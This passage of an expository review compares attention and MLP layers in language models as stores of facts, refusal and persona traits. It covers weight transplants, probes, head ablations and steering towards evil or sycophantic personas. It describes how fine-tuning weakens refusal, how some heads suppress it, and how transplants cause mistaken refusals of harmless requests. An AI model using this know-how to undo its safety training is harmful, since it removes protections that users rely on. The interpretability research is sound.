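Choe and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference but didn't find it. Sharing keys and values among groups of query heads doesn't explain it, because Llama and Qwen models both do this yet behave differently. The width of the MLP layers, the number of heads and the vocabulary size don't consistently separate the two groups of models. The number of layers doesn't explain the difference either, although the ROME paper had suggested that attention might play a larger role in models with fewer layers. DeepSeek's models mostly resemble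 the models they started from, which suggests that the pattern comes from the original architecture or training rather than from DeepSeek's further training.

### Does early attention only assemble names?

These results could have a simpler explanation. Tokenizers split many names into several tokens, and only attention can move information between tokens. An MLP layer at the last token of "Space Needle" can't identify the building until attention has brought in information from "Space". Restoring early attention would therefore improve recall, and knocking it out would impair recall, even if every fact about the building were stored in MLP weights.

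Choe and colleagues tested this by repeating the restoration experiment with 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens. If attention only assembled names, its effect should have disappeared. But Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it still showed a stronger effect of early attention than the GPT models did. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the effect remained in early MLP layers. Choe and colleagues conclude that the reliance on early attention is a property of Qwen models, not a side effect of long names.

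The noise in this experiment affects only the subject's single token. Earlier tokens can't attend to it, so their vectors are the same in the clean and noisy runs. Any information about the subject in the restored attention output must therefore come from how the heads processed the subject's own vector, since the name has no other tokens they could have drawn on.

This rules out name assembly as the whole explanation, at least in the two small Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues tested in this way, but it doesn't establish that attention recalls facts. A head that only copied the subject's vector into another part of the residual stream would give later MLP layers a clean signal to detect, and restoring its output would help them produce the answer. To distinguish copying from recall, researchers would need to check whether the attention output already contains facts about the subject,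 as Geva and colleagues did at the end of the prompt.

Name assembly probably still contributes when names are longer. Liu and colleagues ran causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts and found that attention had its largest effect in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject. A model would have to combine the parts of a name there. MLP layers also had a strong effect, mainly at the last subject token in the middle layers.

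### Editing attention and MLP layers together

Liu and colleagues interpret their tracing results as evidence that attention stores facts. They used these results to design IntAttn-Edit, which applies the MEMIT formula to W_O as well as to the MLP matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, IntAttn-Edit changes attention layers 2 to 4 and MLP layers 4 to 8.

The method uses causal tracing to decide how much to change each kind of layer. For every layer, Liu and colleagues measure how far restoring its clean output closes the gap between the scores of the right answer and a common wrong one. They add up these effects separately for attention (A) and MLP layers (M), and calculate

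α = A / (A + M)

The attention update is then multiplied by α and the MLP update by 1 − α. For Qwen2.5-7B, α is 0.3, so the attention layers receive 30% of their calculated update and the MLP layers receive 70% of theirs. For Mistral-7B, α is only 0.1.

The table compares IntAttn-Edit with two methods that edit only MLP layers. Each method made 500 edits at once, based on a set of factual questions called ZsRE. "Related questions" measures whether an edit carries over to questions that depend on it, and "unrelated answers" measures how often other answers stay the same.

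| Model | Method | Edit succeeds | Related questions | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 83.6% | 54.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | AlphaEdit | 57.5% | 37.8% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | IntAttn-Edit | 86.2% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 91.1% | 54.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 86.9% | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IntAttn-Edit | 92.1% | 56.3% | 34.4% |

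IntAttn-Edit did better than MEMIT on all three measures, but usually by only one to three percentage points. Its largest advantage was on a second dataset, where it succeeded on 77.8% of 500 edits to Mistral-7B, compared with 72.2% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit did better than IntAttn-Edit with 300 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B, succeeding on 95.0% compared with 94.0%, although Liu and colleagues write that their method had the highest success rate on ZsRE for every number of edits.

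These results show that editing can work well with attention layers included, and that leaving them out may make it slightly worse. They are weaker evidence that the outdated facts were in the attention weights. If IntAttn-Edit gained its advantage by correcting those facts, the advantage should be larger in Qwen, where tracing assigned attention three times as large a share as in Mistral. But with 300 or 500 ZsRE edits, the advantage was larger in Mistral.

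Unlike MEMIT, the method also spreads the change over more matrices and makes a smaller change to each MLP matrix, which could reduce side effects regardless of what the attention weights contain. A fairer control would shrink the MLP update by the same amount and apply the remainder to additional MLP layers. Liu and colleagues varied α and found that edits worked best at moderate values. Giving attention a larger share preserved unrelated answers slightly better but made the edits less successful. This suggests that a mixture works better than changing mostly attention, but the best mixture for editing need not reflect where the model stored its facts.

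### Are relations stored differently from entities?

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" combines an entity, France, with a relation, "capital of". ROME and most experiments on MLP layers focus on the subject's last token, so they provide much more evidence about entities than about relations. Several findings suggest that models handle the two differently.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined attention heads on prompts that ask, for example, which sport a person plays. Subject heads attend mainly to the person's name and contribute facts about that person, sometimes including facts irrelevant to the question. Relation heads attend mainly to the words that express the relation, and don't favour the right answer for that person. Mixed heads attend to both. The model adds these contributions, much as in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only solution, where "France" and "capital"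 each support several answers, but Paris is the only one they both support.

The words that express a relation also seem to need less processing than the subject. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers early-layer vectors for these words, it impaired extraction less than using early-layer vectors for the subject had. This suggests that the relation was ready for use very early in the model.

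Relations may come first during training as well. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified model with a single attention head, trained on many more subjects than relations, goes through a stage where it has learned the relations but not yet the subjects. At that stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Small models went through the same stage in experiments. But in this case the same attention weights eventually learned both, so learning relations and subjects at different times doesn't imply storing them in different layers.

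Most of this evidence concerns how models recall or learn relations, not where they store them. The closest thing to evidence about storage comes from comparing two interventions. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads for "country to capital", Pythia 12B lost every capital they tested, whereas a ROME edit to an MLP matrix changes the answer for one subject. This would make sense if MLP weights held more of the information specific to each entity and attention weights held more of the information a relation shares across entities. The comparison is only suggestive, because removing up to 150 attention heads is a much larger intervention than a rank-one change to a single matrix.

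## Is refusal located in MLP layers or in attention?

Refusal is in one way easier to study than facts, because developers add much of it late in training. Researchers can often get versions of the same model from before and after that stage and swap parts between them. A recent experiment of this kind points to MLP weights, while several other studies have found attention heads on which refusal depends. Both can be right, because refusing a harmful request takes at least two steps. The model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then produce words such as "I can't help with that". Attention seems to contribute more to recognizing harm, and MLP layers more to producing the refusal.

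### Moving weights into a model that complies

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights from a safety-trained donor model into its base model, using two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the base is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that answers many harmful requests, and the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. In the Llama pair, the base is Llama-3.1-8B and the donor is a safety-tuned version called saferlhf_ultra_sft. The researchers replaced either all of the base's attention weights or all of its MLP weights with the donor's, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

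They drew the requests from three public collections and kept only those that the donor refused and the base answered, up to 30 from each. The base therefore scores 0 and the donor 30.

| Model pair | Requests | Base | Donor's attention weights | Donor's MLP weights | Complete donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 0 | 5 | 19 | 30 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 0 | 2 | 17 | 30 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 0 | 10 | 27 | 30 |
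| Llama | TwinPrompt | 0 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

In every test, the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 new requests with the Qwen pair, the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals and the attention weights transferred 8.

The MLP weights also transferred refusals of harmless requests. Of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, the Qwen hybrid with the donor's MLP weights refused 11, and the one with the donor's attention weights refused none. In the larger test, they refused 33 and 2 out of 100, respectively. The researchers again kept only requests that the donor refused and the base answered, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. But they show that the MLP weights transferred the donor's correct refusals about twice as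 fully as its mistaken ones. The Llama hybrid was more selective, refusing none of 5 harmless TwinPrompt requests and 3 of 18 from SGXSTest.

The table also resembles the toy model's two-by-two comparison and suggests that attention and MLP weights interact. On SGXSTest in the Llama pair, the attention weights transferred no refusals and the MLP weights only 4. The other 26 appeared only in the complete donor, which has both. A few of these may depend on other weights, such as the embeddings, or on chance, since the models sample their answers. On AdvBench in the Qwen pair, the two counts add up to 37 for only 30 requests, so for at least seven requests either transplant alone was enough to produce a refusal.

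### Do MLP weights transfer more because there are more of them?

The MLP transplants replaced far more weights than the attention transplants. In the Qwen pair, each MLP layer has about 204 million weights and each attention layer about 29 million, so the researchers replaced 5.7 billion MLP weights but only 0.8 billion attention weights. In the Llama pair, the ratio is about four to one. Even if refusal were spread evenly over all the weights, the MLP transplants should transfer more of it. Zong and colleagues don't control for the number of weights replaced.

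Their other results allow a rough comparison, however, because they also transplanted MLP layers in blocks of four. In the Qwen models, such a block has about 815 million weights, almost as many as all 28 attention layers together (822 million).

| Requests (Qwen pair) | All attention weights | One MLP block, lowest to highest of seven | All MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 1 to 7 | 19 |
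| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 0 to 3 | 17 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 4 to 10 | 27 |
| Larger test (100) | 8 | 4 to 13 | 61 |

Most of the MLP advantage disappears when the comparison uses roughly equal numbers of weights. In the three smaller tests, the average MLP block transferred 3.6, 2.4 and 6.7 refusals, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for attention. In the Llama pair, two MLP blocks match the attention layers in size. The pairs of blocks that the researchers' search selected transferred 4, 1 and 2 refusals, compared with 5, 0 and 0 for attention.

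This comparison is also confounded. The attention weights came from every layer of the donor, while an MLP block came from four neighbouring layers, and a transplant may work better just because it spans every layer. Training may also have changed one kind of weight more than the other. A better control would transplant one seventh of the neurons from every MLP layer. For now, the evidence supports the claim that MLP weights as a whole transfer more refusal than attention weights, but it doesn't establish that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

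### How special are layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues also looked for the MLP layers that matter most for refusal. On the 100 requests, the block at layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals, 13. They then ran a greedy search, which starts from the base model and repeatedly adds whichever block brings the largest gain. Layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches (two model pairs and three sets of requests), and they concluded that refusal is concentrated there.

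The six-out-of-six result is weaker than it sounds. On SGXSTest in the Qwen pair, five of the seven blocks tied at 3 refusals. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced only 2, 0 and 1 refusals. Where no block produced any refusals, the tie-breaker was the number of safe answers that were not refusals. On TwinPrompt, the eight Llama blocks produced a total of 3 refusals when tested individually but 21 when tested together, so refusal in that model can't be attributed to any one block.

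The blocks' effects aren't additive in the Qwen pair either. On TwinPrompt, six blocks produced 24 refusals, and adding the last block reduced this to 19 while raising mistaken refusals from 9 to 11. In the Llama pair, adding the seventh block reduced refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. Zong and colleagues infer that some blocks interfere with others.

Some of these drops may be noise. The researchers added the blocks in three different orders and tested each hybrid on 30 harmless requests from OR-Bench. Once all seven blocks are in place, the three hybrids are the same model, yet it refused 3 requests in two of the tests and 6 in the other. The fall from 64 refusals to 61 that the researchers report for the larger test is therefore weak evidence of interference. The drops from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4 are more substantial, but a greedy search picks the highest count at each step, so its peaks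 are probably partly due to chance.

### Recognizing harm and writing refusal

A transplant shows which weights transfer refusal, but not what those weights do. Weng and colleagues looked instead at the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. They studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and its "Instruct" version, which was trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

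Their recognition score measures how well a linear probe separates harmful from harmless prompts using only what one layer adds to the residual stream. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used probes to compare the residual stream before and after each addition.

Their writing score measures how far a layer pushes the model towards refusing. They apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if it had to answer at that point. This gives every vocabulary item w a score z_w(h), where h is the state of the stream. With R as a set of tokens that typically open a refusal and C as a set that open a helpful answer, the refusal evidence in h is

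E(h) = log Σ_{r in R} exp z_r(h) − log Σ_{c in C} exp z_c(h)

A layer's writing score is the change in E when the layer adds its output. Some layers might raise E on every prompt, so the researchers measure harm-selective writing, which is the average score on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If an MLP layer raises E on average by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2.5.

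Averaged over layers, recognition of harm was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the difference was largest in early layers. Early attention layers also made harm easier to read in the residual stream, while MLP layers left it about as easy to read or slightly harder. MLP outputs also carried information about harm, probably because the MLP layers' input already contained it.

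Writing showed the opposite pattern, with MLP layers writing more refusal in total than attention layers in all 18 Instruct models. Further training increased the MLP total in all 18 pairs and the attention total in 12, but it did not make harm consistently easier to recognize. Base models could already distinguish harmful requests, so the training seems mainly to have taught them how to respond to those requests.

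The MLP writing also moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive MLP writing in the median base model and 64% in the median Instruct model. In reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, MLP writing stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the first word of the answer.

Weng and colleagues checked whether these results depend on which words they chose. They tried four lists of refusal and compliance tokens in each of three models, and MLP layers wrote more than attention layers in 11 of the 12 combinations. MLP layers in Instruct models also pushed about 4.2 times as strongly towards refusal words as towards matched sets of unrelated words, compared with 1.6 times for attention layers.

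### Does attention act through the MLP layers?

If attention recognizes harm and MLP layers turn that recognition into a refusal, interfering with the MLP layers should block the effect of attention. Weng and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. While the model processed a harmless prompt, they replaced the outputs of several attention layers with the outputs from the matching harmful prompt. In Gemma4-12B, this raised refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100 harmless prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held a few later MLP layers at their original outputs, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the three counts were 11, 39 and 14.

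Holding any later layer at its original output might have had this effect, so they also compared MLP layers with attention layers at the same depths, using new prompts. The table shows how much of the shift in refusal evidence disappeared. A negative number means the shift grew.

| Model | Later MLP outputs restored | Later attention outputs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
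| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

This is better evidence for a pathway from attention to MLP layers than the two scores are, because it shows that the MLP layers respond to what attention has changed. It also makes it hard to attribute refusal to MLP layers alone, since the experiment began by changing only attention.

The strength of the pathway varies considerably between models. In Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the MLP outputs removed only 19% of the shift in one direction and 11% in the other. In some models, the choice of layers made only a modest difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the selected MLP layers removed 64% of the shift on the original prompts, while restoring a random set of later MLP layers removed 49%. The comparison with attention matched the number and depth of the layers but not the size of the vectors they add, so part of the MLP advantage could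 be due to larger outputs.

### Middle layers or late layers?

Zong and colleagues' best block is 26% to 41% of the way through the network, depending on the model, while Weng and colleagues found most of the writing in the last quarter. The way the writing score works can explain much of this difference.

Suppose a middle MLP layer adds 1 to a direction that stands for "refuse this", and the unembedding matrix ignores that direction. A late MLP layer then adds 5 in response to the direction for words such as "Sorry". The middle layer gets a writing score of 0 and the late layer gets 5, although the late layer would have added nothing without the middle one. If safety training changed the middle layer, transplanting that layer could transfer the refusal. The writing score and the transplant would then point to different layers, even though both methods were working correctly.

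A score based on vocabulary is likely to favour late layers because the unembedding matrix is fitted to the final state of the residual stream, and earlier layers can pass on information in forms that only later layers use. Geva and colleagues similarly found in their early work on MLP neurons that value vectors in the lower layers hardly matched the model's next words. Trying other lists of refusal words doesn't remove the problem, because every list goes through the same unembedding matrix.

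The transplants offer some support for this account. When Zong and colleagues moved only layers 8 to 11 of the Qwen donor, the hybrid refused 13 of 100 requests that the base model had answered. All the later layers still had the base model's weights, so they must already have been able to produce the words of a refusal. Calculating writing scores for such a hybrid would test the account further. If the account is right, the late MLP layers should write more refusal than they do in the base model, even though their weights are the same.

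Part of the late concentration may also come from how Weng and colleagues compared the models. In the main experiment, they gave Instruct models their usual chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the answer begins, but gave base models none. When they used the same plain text for both versions in six pairs, MLP writing still increased with training in all six, but the share in the last quarter of the network rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 25% to 23%, and the strongest layer moved from 74% to 58% of the way through the network. The increase in MLP writing is therefore a more reliable finding than its shift to the end of the network.

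The transplants also don't consistently single out the middle layers. When Zong and colleagues moved both attention and MLP weights in one half of the network, the second half of the Qwen donor transferred 44 refusals out of 100 and the first half transferred 24. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18, 2 and 10 refusals in the three tests, and the second half transferred 0, 2 and 0.

Comparing refusals made for different reasons gives another view of the order of events. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied requests that a model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge and requests that it shouldn't answer. Asking for an invented person's phone number is an example of the first type, and asking for a real private person's number is an example of the second. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each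 set contains one request of each type and, for each, a closely worded counterpart that the model should answer.

For each type, Son and colleagues calculated the average change in the residual stream from the answerable prompt to the one that leads to refusal. The two changes pointed in similar directions, and their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 between 25% and 50% of the way through the network. The differences between the types became pronounced only in the last layers. There, the direction the two types shared favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". The researchers describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later.

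That fits the idea that middle layers determine whether the model refuses and late layers determine the wording, but it doesn't favour MLP layers over attention or the reverse. Activations moved less along the shared direction when the attention heads that contributed most to it were knocked out than when random heads were. MLP layers in the last tenth of the network contributed most to the part specific to missing knowledge. These tests measured changes in activations, not in the model's answers, so they are weaker evidence about what causes a refusal.

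### Recognition can survive when refusal weakens

If recognizing harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, one should be able to fail without the other. Further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new training data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined this known side effect in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They compared eight chat models with 138 versions that had gone through such training. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

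The researchers trained linear probes for harmfulness on the original models and applied them unchanged to the new versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, the distance between the two groups shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, and to 87% in the others. The distance was smaller in versions whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

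The probe at the template's last token was trained to detect harmfulness, but it may come closer to measuring the model's inclination to refuse. In the original models, it flagged between 47% and 83% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful and that chat models often refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged at most 6% of them. So the models still represented that a request was harmful, but this representation had less influence on the state from which they began their answer.

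The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources. For those requests, the reading at the end of the request kept a median of 84% of its original separation in the versions with weakened refusal. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

In most of the 138 versions, the training adjusted only attention weights, through LoRA adapters, and left the MLP weights unchanged. The researchers took separate readings from attention and MLP outputs in 46 versions, 40 of them trained this way, and found that the signal before the answer had shrunk slightly more in the MLP outputs. In the versions with weakened refusal, MLP outputs kept a median of 37% of the original separation, compared with 48% for attention outputs. Someone who measured only MLP activations could easily have concluded that the training damaged the MLP layers, even though the MLP weights were unchanged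 in most cases.

Information about the request can reach the end of the template only through attention, so the training may have changed what attention carries there, and the MLP layers may then be responding to a weaker signal. Cao and colleagues do not establish how recognition at one position leads to refusal at the other.

### Attention heads that support or suppress refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal only among attention heads and found it there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* that safe behaviour in four chat models depends heavily on a small share of the heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Training a model so that more heads contribute made it more robust. These results show that certain heads are necessary for refusal, but the researchers did not test MLP layers for comparison.

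We would also expect some attention heads to be necessary for refusal if attention supplies the information that MLP layers use. This is consistent with the small effect of transplanting attention weights, because a head can be necessary for refusal even if safety training hardly changed it.

Some reasoning models refuse less when they think at length. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 23% of a set of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15% with it off. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that harmful and harmless requests were clearly distinguishable inside the model in both modes. However, with reasoning on, the signal for refusing overlapped with the signal for complying.

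When reasoning is off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would normally go. Yan and colleagues identified heads that attend to this space just before the answer. Disabling them weakened the internal signal for refusal more than disabling random heads did. The most influential of these heads were in the lower layers, unlike those that Huang and colleagues found. The two studies selected heads in different ways, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, but which heads count as a model's "safety heads" depends on the selection method.

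Some attention heads work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and tracked its score through the chain of thought of several reasoning models. In models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

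They interpret this as the models intending to refuse and then suppressing the intention. But the probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and normal answers in ordinary conversations, so it may detect harmful content as much as an inclination to refuse. In that case, a high score during the reasoning would mean only that the model recognizes harm. This would agree with Weng and colleagues, who could read harm throughout the reasoning but found little refusal signal being written until the answer began. The effect of disabling the heads doesn't depend on what the probe measures, so those heads probably do hold refusal back.

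Yin and colleagues examined both Qwen models from the transplant study, so the two studies can be roughly compared. If safety training had worked mainly by changing the heads that suppress refusal, the donor's attention weights should have transferred many refusals to the base, but they transferred 8 out of 100. It seems more likely that the training left most of these heads alone and strengthened refusal elsewhere, largely in MLP layers, although nobody has tested this directly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they underexplored MLP layers.

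### What a study of only one component would conclude

For studies that measured both kinds of layer, the table shows what researchers might have concluded if they had measured only one.

| Result | MLP data only | Attention data only |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanting weights in the Qwen pair (Zong and colleagues) | MLP weights transfer most refusals (61 of 100) | Attention weights transfer a few refusals (8 of 100) |
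| Probing layer outputs (Weng and colleagues) | MLP layers recognize harm | Attention layers recognize harm |
| Replacing layer outputs (Weng and colleagues) | MLP outputs control refusal | Attention outputs control refusal |
| Further training on harmless data (Cao and colleagues) | The refusal signal shrinks in MLP layers | The refusal signal shrinks in attention layers |

In three of the four rows, an MLP-only study and a heads-only study would both have sound data, and each could report that it had located refusal in the component it examined. The MLP-only study would miss that harm is easier to read from attention and that changing attention alone can cause a refusal. The heads-only study would miss that much of the effect of changing attention passes through later MLP layers, and that safety training strengthens MLP writing more consistently than attention writing. Only the transplants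 give clearly stronger results for one component, and the number of weights could account for much of the difference.

Which component researchers study also affects how they would try to make refusal more robust. Huang and colleagues spread refusal over more attention heads, and their models were harder to jailbreak. Zong and colleagues, who worry that refusal depends on a few MLP blocks, suggest spreading it more widely across the network. A model with many redundant heads could still rely on a few MLP layers to turn the heads' signal into a refusal, and training that protects those layers would not help if the signal never reached them.

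## Are persona traits, toxicity and values kept in MLP neurons?

A refusal is usually recognizable from the first few words of an answer, whereas humour, flattery or malice can affect every sentence. Developers also don't always train such traits in deliberately, so researchers often can't compare models from before and after that training. Most have instead steered models towards a trait or looked for neurons whose activity changes with it. Studies of persona traits that measured both attention and MLP layers found that attention plays an important role. For toxicity and values, however, nearly all the evidence comes from searches that considered only MLP neurons.

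### Three attention heads that change a model's persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic (flattering and agreeing with the user), hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate, and "loser" (defeatist). For each persona, they used five system prompts that ask for the trait and five neutral ones that discourage it. The model answered the same 20 questions under all of them. At any chosen site in the model, the steering vector is

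v = (average activation with persona prompts) − (average activation with neutral prompts)

where both averages cover all the tokens of the answers. To steer the model, they added αv at that site while it wrote each token. The coefficient α sets the strength.

They calculated a vector for the output of each attention and MLP layer, then gave the model a neutral prompt and added one vector at a time, with α = 2.5. Only the vector from one attention layer made the persona much stronger. This was layer 20 in Qwen (layer 19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in Llama. The MLP vectors had minimal effect. The persona's direction in the residual stream turned sharply at the same attention layer and then stayed nearly constant to the end of the network.

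Within that layer, Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the layer's whole persona vector. Three heads stood out in each model, which they named "style modulation heads". For hallucination in Qwen, they used three different heads in layer 19. They also gave Qwen a persona prompt while setting the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero. This sharply weakened the persona, while zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable.

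Coherence matters because strong steering can ruin a model's answers. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. In one example, Qwen was given a humorous system prompt and asked about recycling, and its answer scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. Steering the residual stream with α = 1 raised humour to 91.2 but cut coherence to 45.6. With α = 2.5, the answer was mostly gibberish and scored 55.9 for humour and 0.3 for coherence.

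They therefore compared steering sites by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table gives three examples of strengthening a trait under a neutral prompt.

| Where they added the vector | Humorous, Qwen2.5-7B | Loser, Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucinating, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after the attention layer | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
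| Output of the attention layer | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| The three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Steering the three heads worked best in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both models, all six personas, and both strengthening and suppression. The exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening harmful personas. Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had style modulation heads, but in several layers instead of one.

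### Is this a fair test of MLP layers?

The same coefficient can produce interventions of different sizes because the steering vectors keep their natural lengths. Setting α = 2.5 adds a longer vector wherever the persona prompts change the activations more. If the prompts change an attention layer's output by a vector of length 4 and an MLP layer's output by a vector of length 1, this coefficient adds a vector of length 10 at the attention layer and one of length 2.5 at the MLP layer. The MLP layer would need α = 10 to match.

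Equal coefficients multiply every layer's own contribution to the persona by the same factor, so using them is a reasonable way to find the layers that contribute most. They are poorly suited to measuring how well each layer could control the persona, because for that researchers would need to match the lengths of the vectors, or raise each coefficient until coherence falls to the same level.

Izawa and colleagues varied the coefficients from 0.5 to at least 10 in the comparison that produced the table, but none of the sites was an MLP output. The row for the MLP layer refers to the residual stream after that layer, which includes everything earlier layers added. In the test that included MLP outputs, they steered one layer at a time. If 20 MLP layers each contributed a little to a persona, that test would make all of them look unimportant.

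The arithmetic of the residual stream raises a more basic problem. Adding αv to the output of an MLP layer gives

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′) + αv

and adding αv to the residual stream just after the layer gives exactly the same result. If a vector taken from the MLP output does little and a vector taken from the residual stream does a lot, the vectors must be responsible, because the place is the same. This applies to heads as well. Adding αv to a head's result before the output matrix adds αW_O v to the residual stream after the attention layer. Steering the three heads probably works better because their activations yield a cleaner vector for the persona. This fits the explanation that Izawa and colleagues give, which is that the residual stream mixes the persona with unrelated information.

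The results also don't show that the heads store the persona. In these experiments, the persona comes from the system prompt, so some attention layer has to carry it to the answer. Knocking out the heads that carry it should weaken the persona even if MLP weights hold everything the model has learned about how evil or humorous characters talk. Steering the heads can produce jokes without a humorous prompt, but later layers still have to turn the heads' output into jokes.

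### Early MLP layers interpret the persona

Izawa and colleagues took their vectors only from the tokens of the answer, so they would have missed any MLP layer that processes the persona's description in the prompt. Poonia and Jain (2025) examined the prompt in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with system prompts that differed in a single word, such as "good student", "bad student" or "Asian student". They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The personas had small effects on average. Negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones.

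For activation patching, Poonia and Jain selected questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as another. They ran the model as the persona that failed, replaced one layer's output with its output from the successful run, and calculated

effect = (change in the correct answer's score) − (average change over all four answers)

In Llama-3.2-1B, MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently larger effects than other layers across ten pairs of personas. Replacing the first MLP layer's output only at the word that names the persona worked almost as well as replacing it everywhere. The early MLP layers affected the answer only through later layers. When Poonia and Jain replaced early MLP outputs from a racial persona with outputs from a persona such as "good student", several attention heads in the middle layers attended less to the word naming the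 persona.

This resembles the split between MLP and attention roles that Geva and colleagues found for factual recall. It suggests that MLP weights supply some of what a persona word implies, and that attention makes this information available where the model produces its answer.

However, the experiment's design makes part of the pattern almost inevitable. The prompts differ in one word, so early in the network there are few other positions where MLP outputs could differ much. A useful control would be to swap a word unrelated to personas. If the early MLP layers had just as large an effect, they would be interpreting words in general. The experiment also measures only the choice between four letters, whereas the steering experiments measure the style of a whole answer.

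Other researchers assume a role for MLP layers without testing it. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure personality from activations instead of questionnaires. For each trait, they average the activations under a prompt that encourages it, a prompt that discourages it and a neutral prompt. They then calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line from the discouraged average to the encouraged one. If the model's answers score 10 for extraversion under the discouraging prompt and 90 under the encouraging one, and the neutral average is a quarter of the way along, the model's score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30.

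The measurement uses the model's hidden state and does not single out MLP layers. But in the accompanying theory, Ma and colleagues assume that giving a model a persona through training substantially changes some rows of an MLP weight matrix and hardly changes the rest. They use this assumption to prove that the persona acts along a single direction and that the selected MLP rows account for most of it. The proof can't count as evidence that personas are in MLP weights, because that is one of its premises.

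### Does preference training suppress a few toxic neurons?

Toxic language differs from a prompted persona because models can produce it without being asked. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied it in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments from the final residual stream, then collected the 128 value vectors that pointed most closely in the probe's direction. Several of these vectors favour swear words or insults when converted into vocabulary scores. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

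Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train models on preferences. Each training example has a prompt with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and training minimizes

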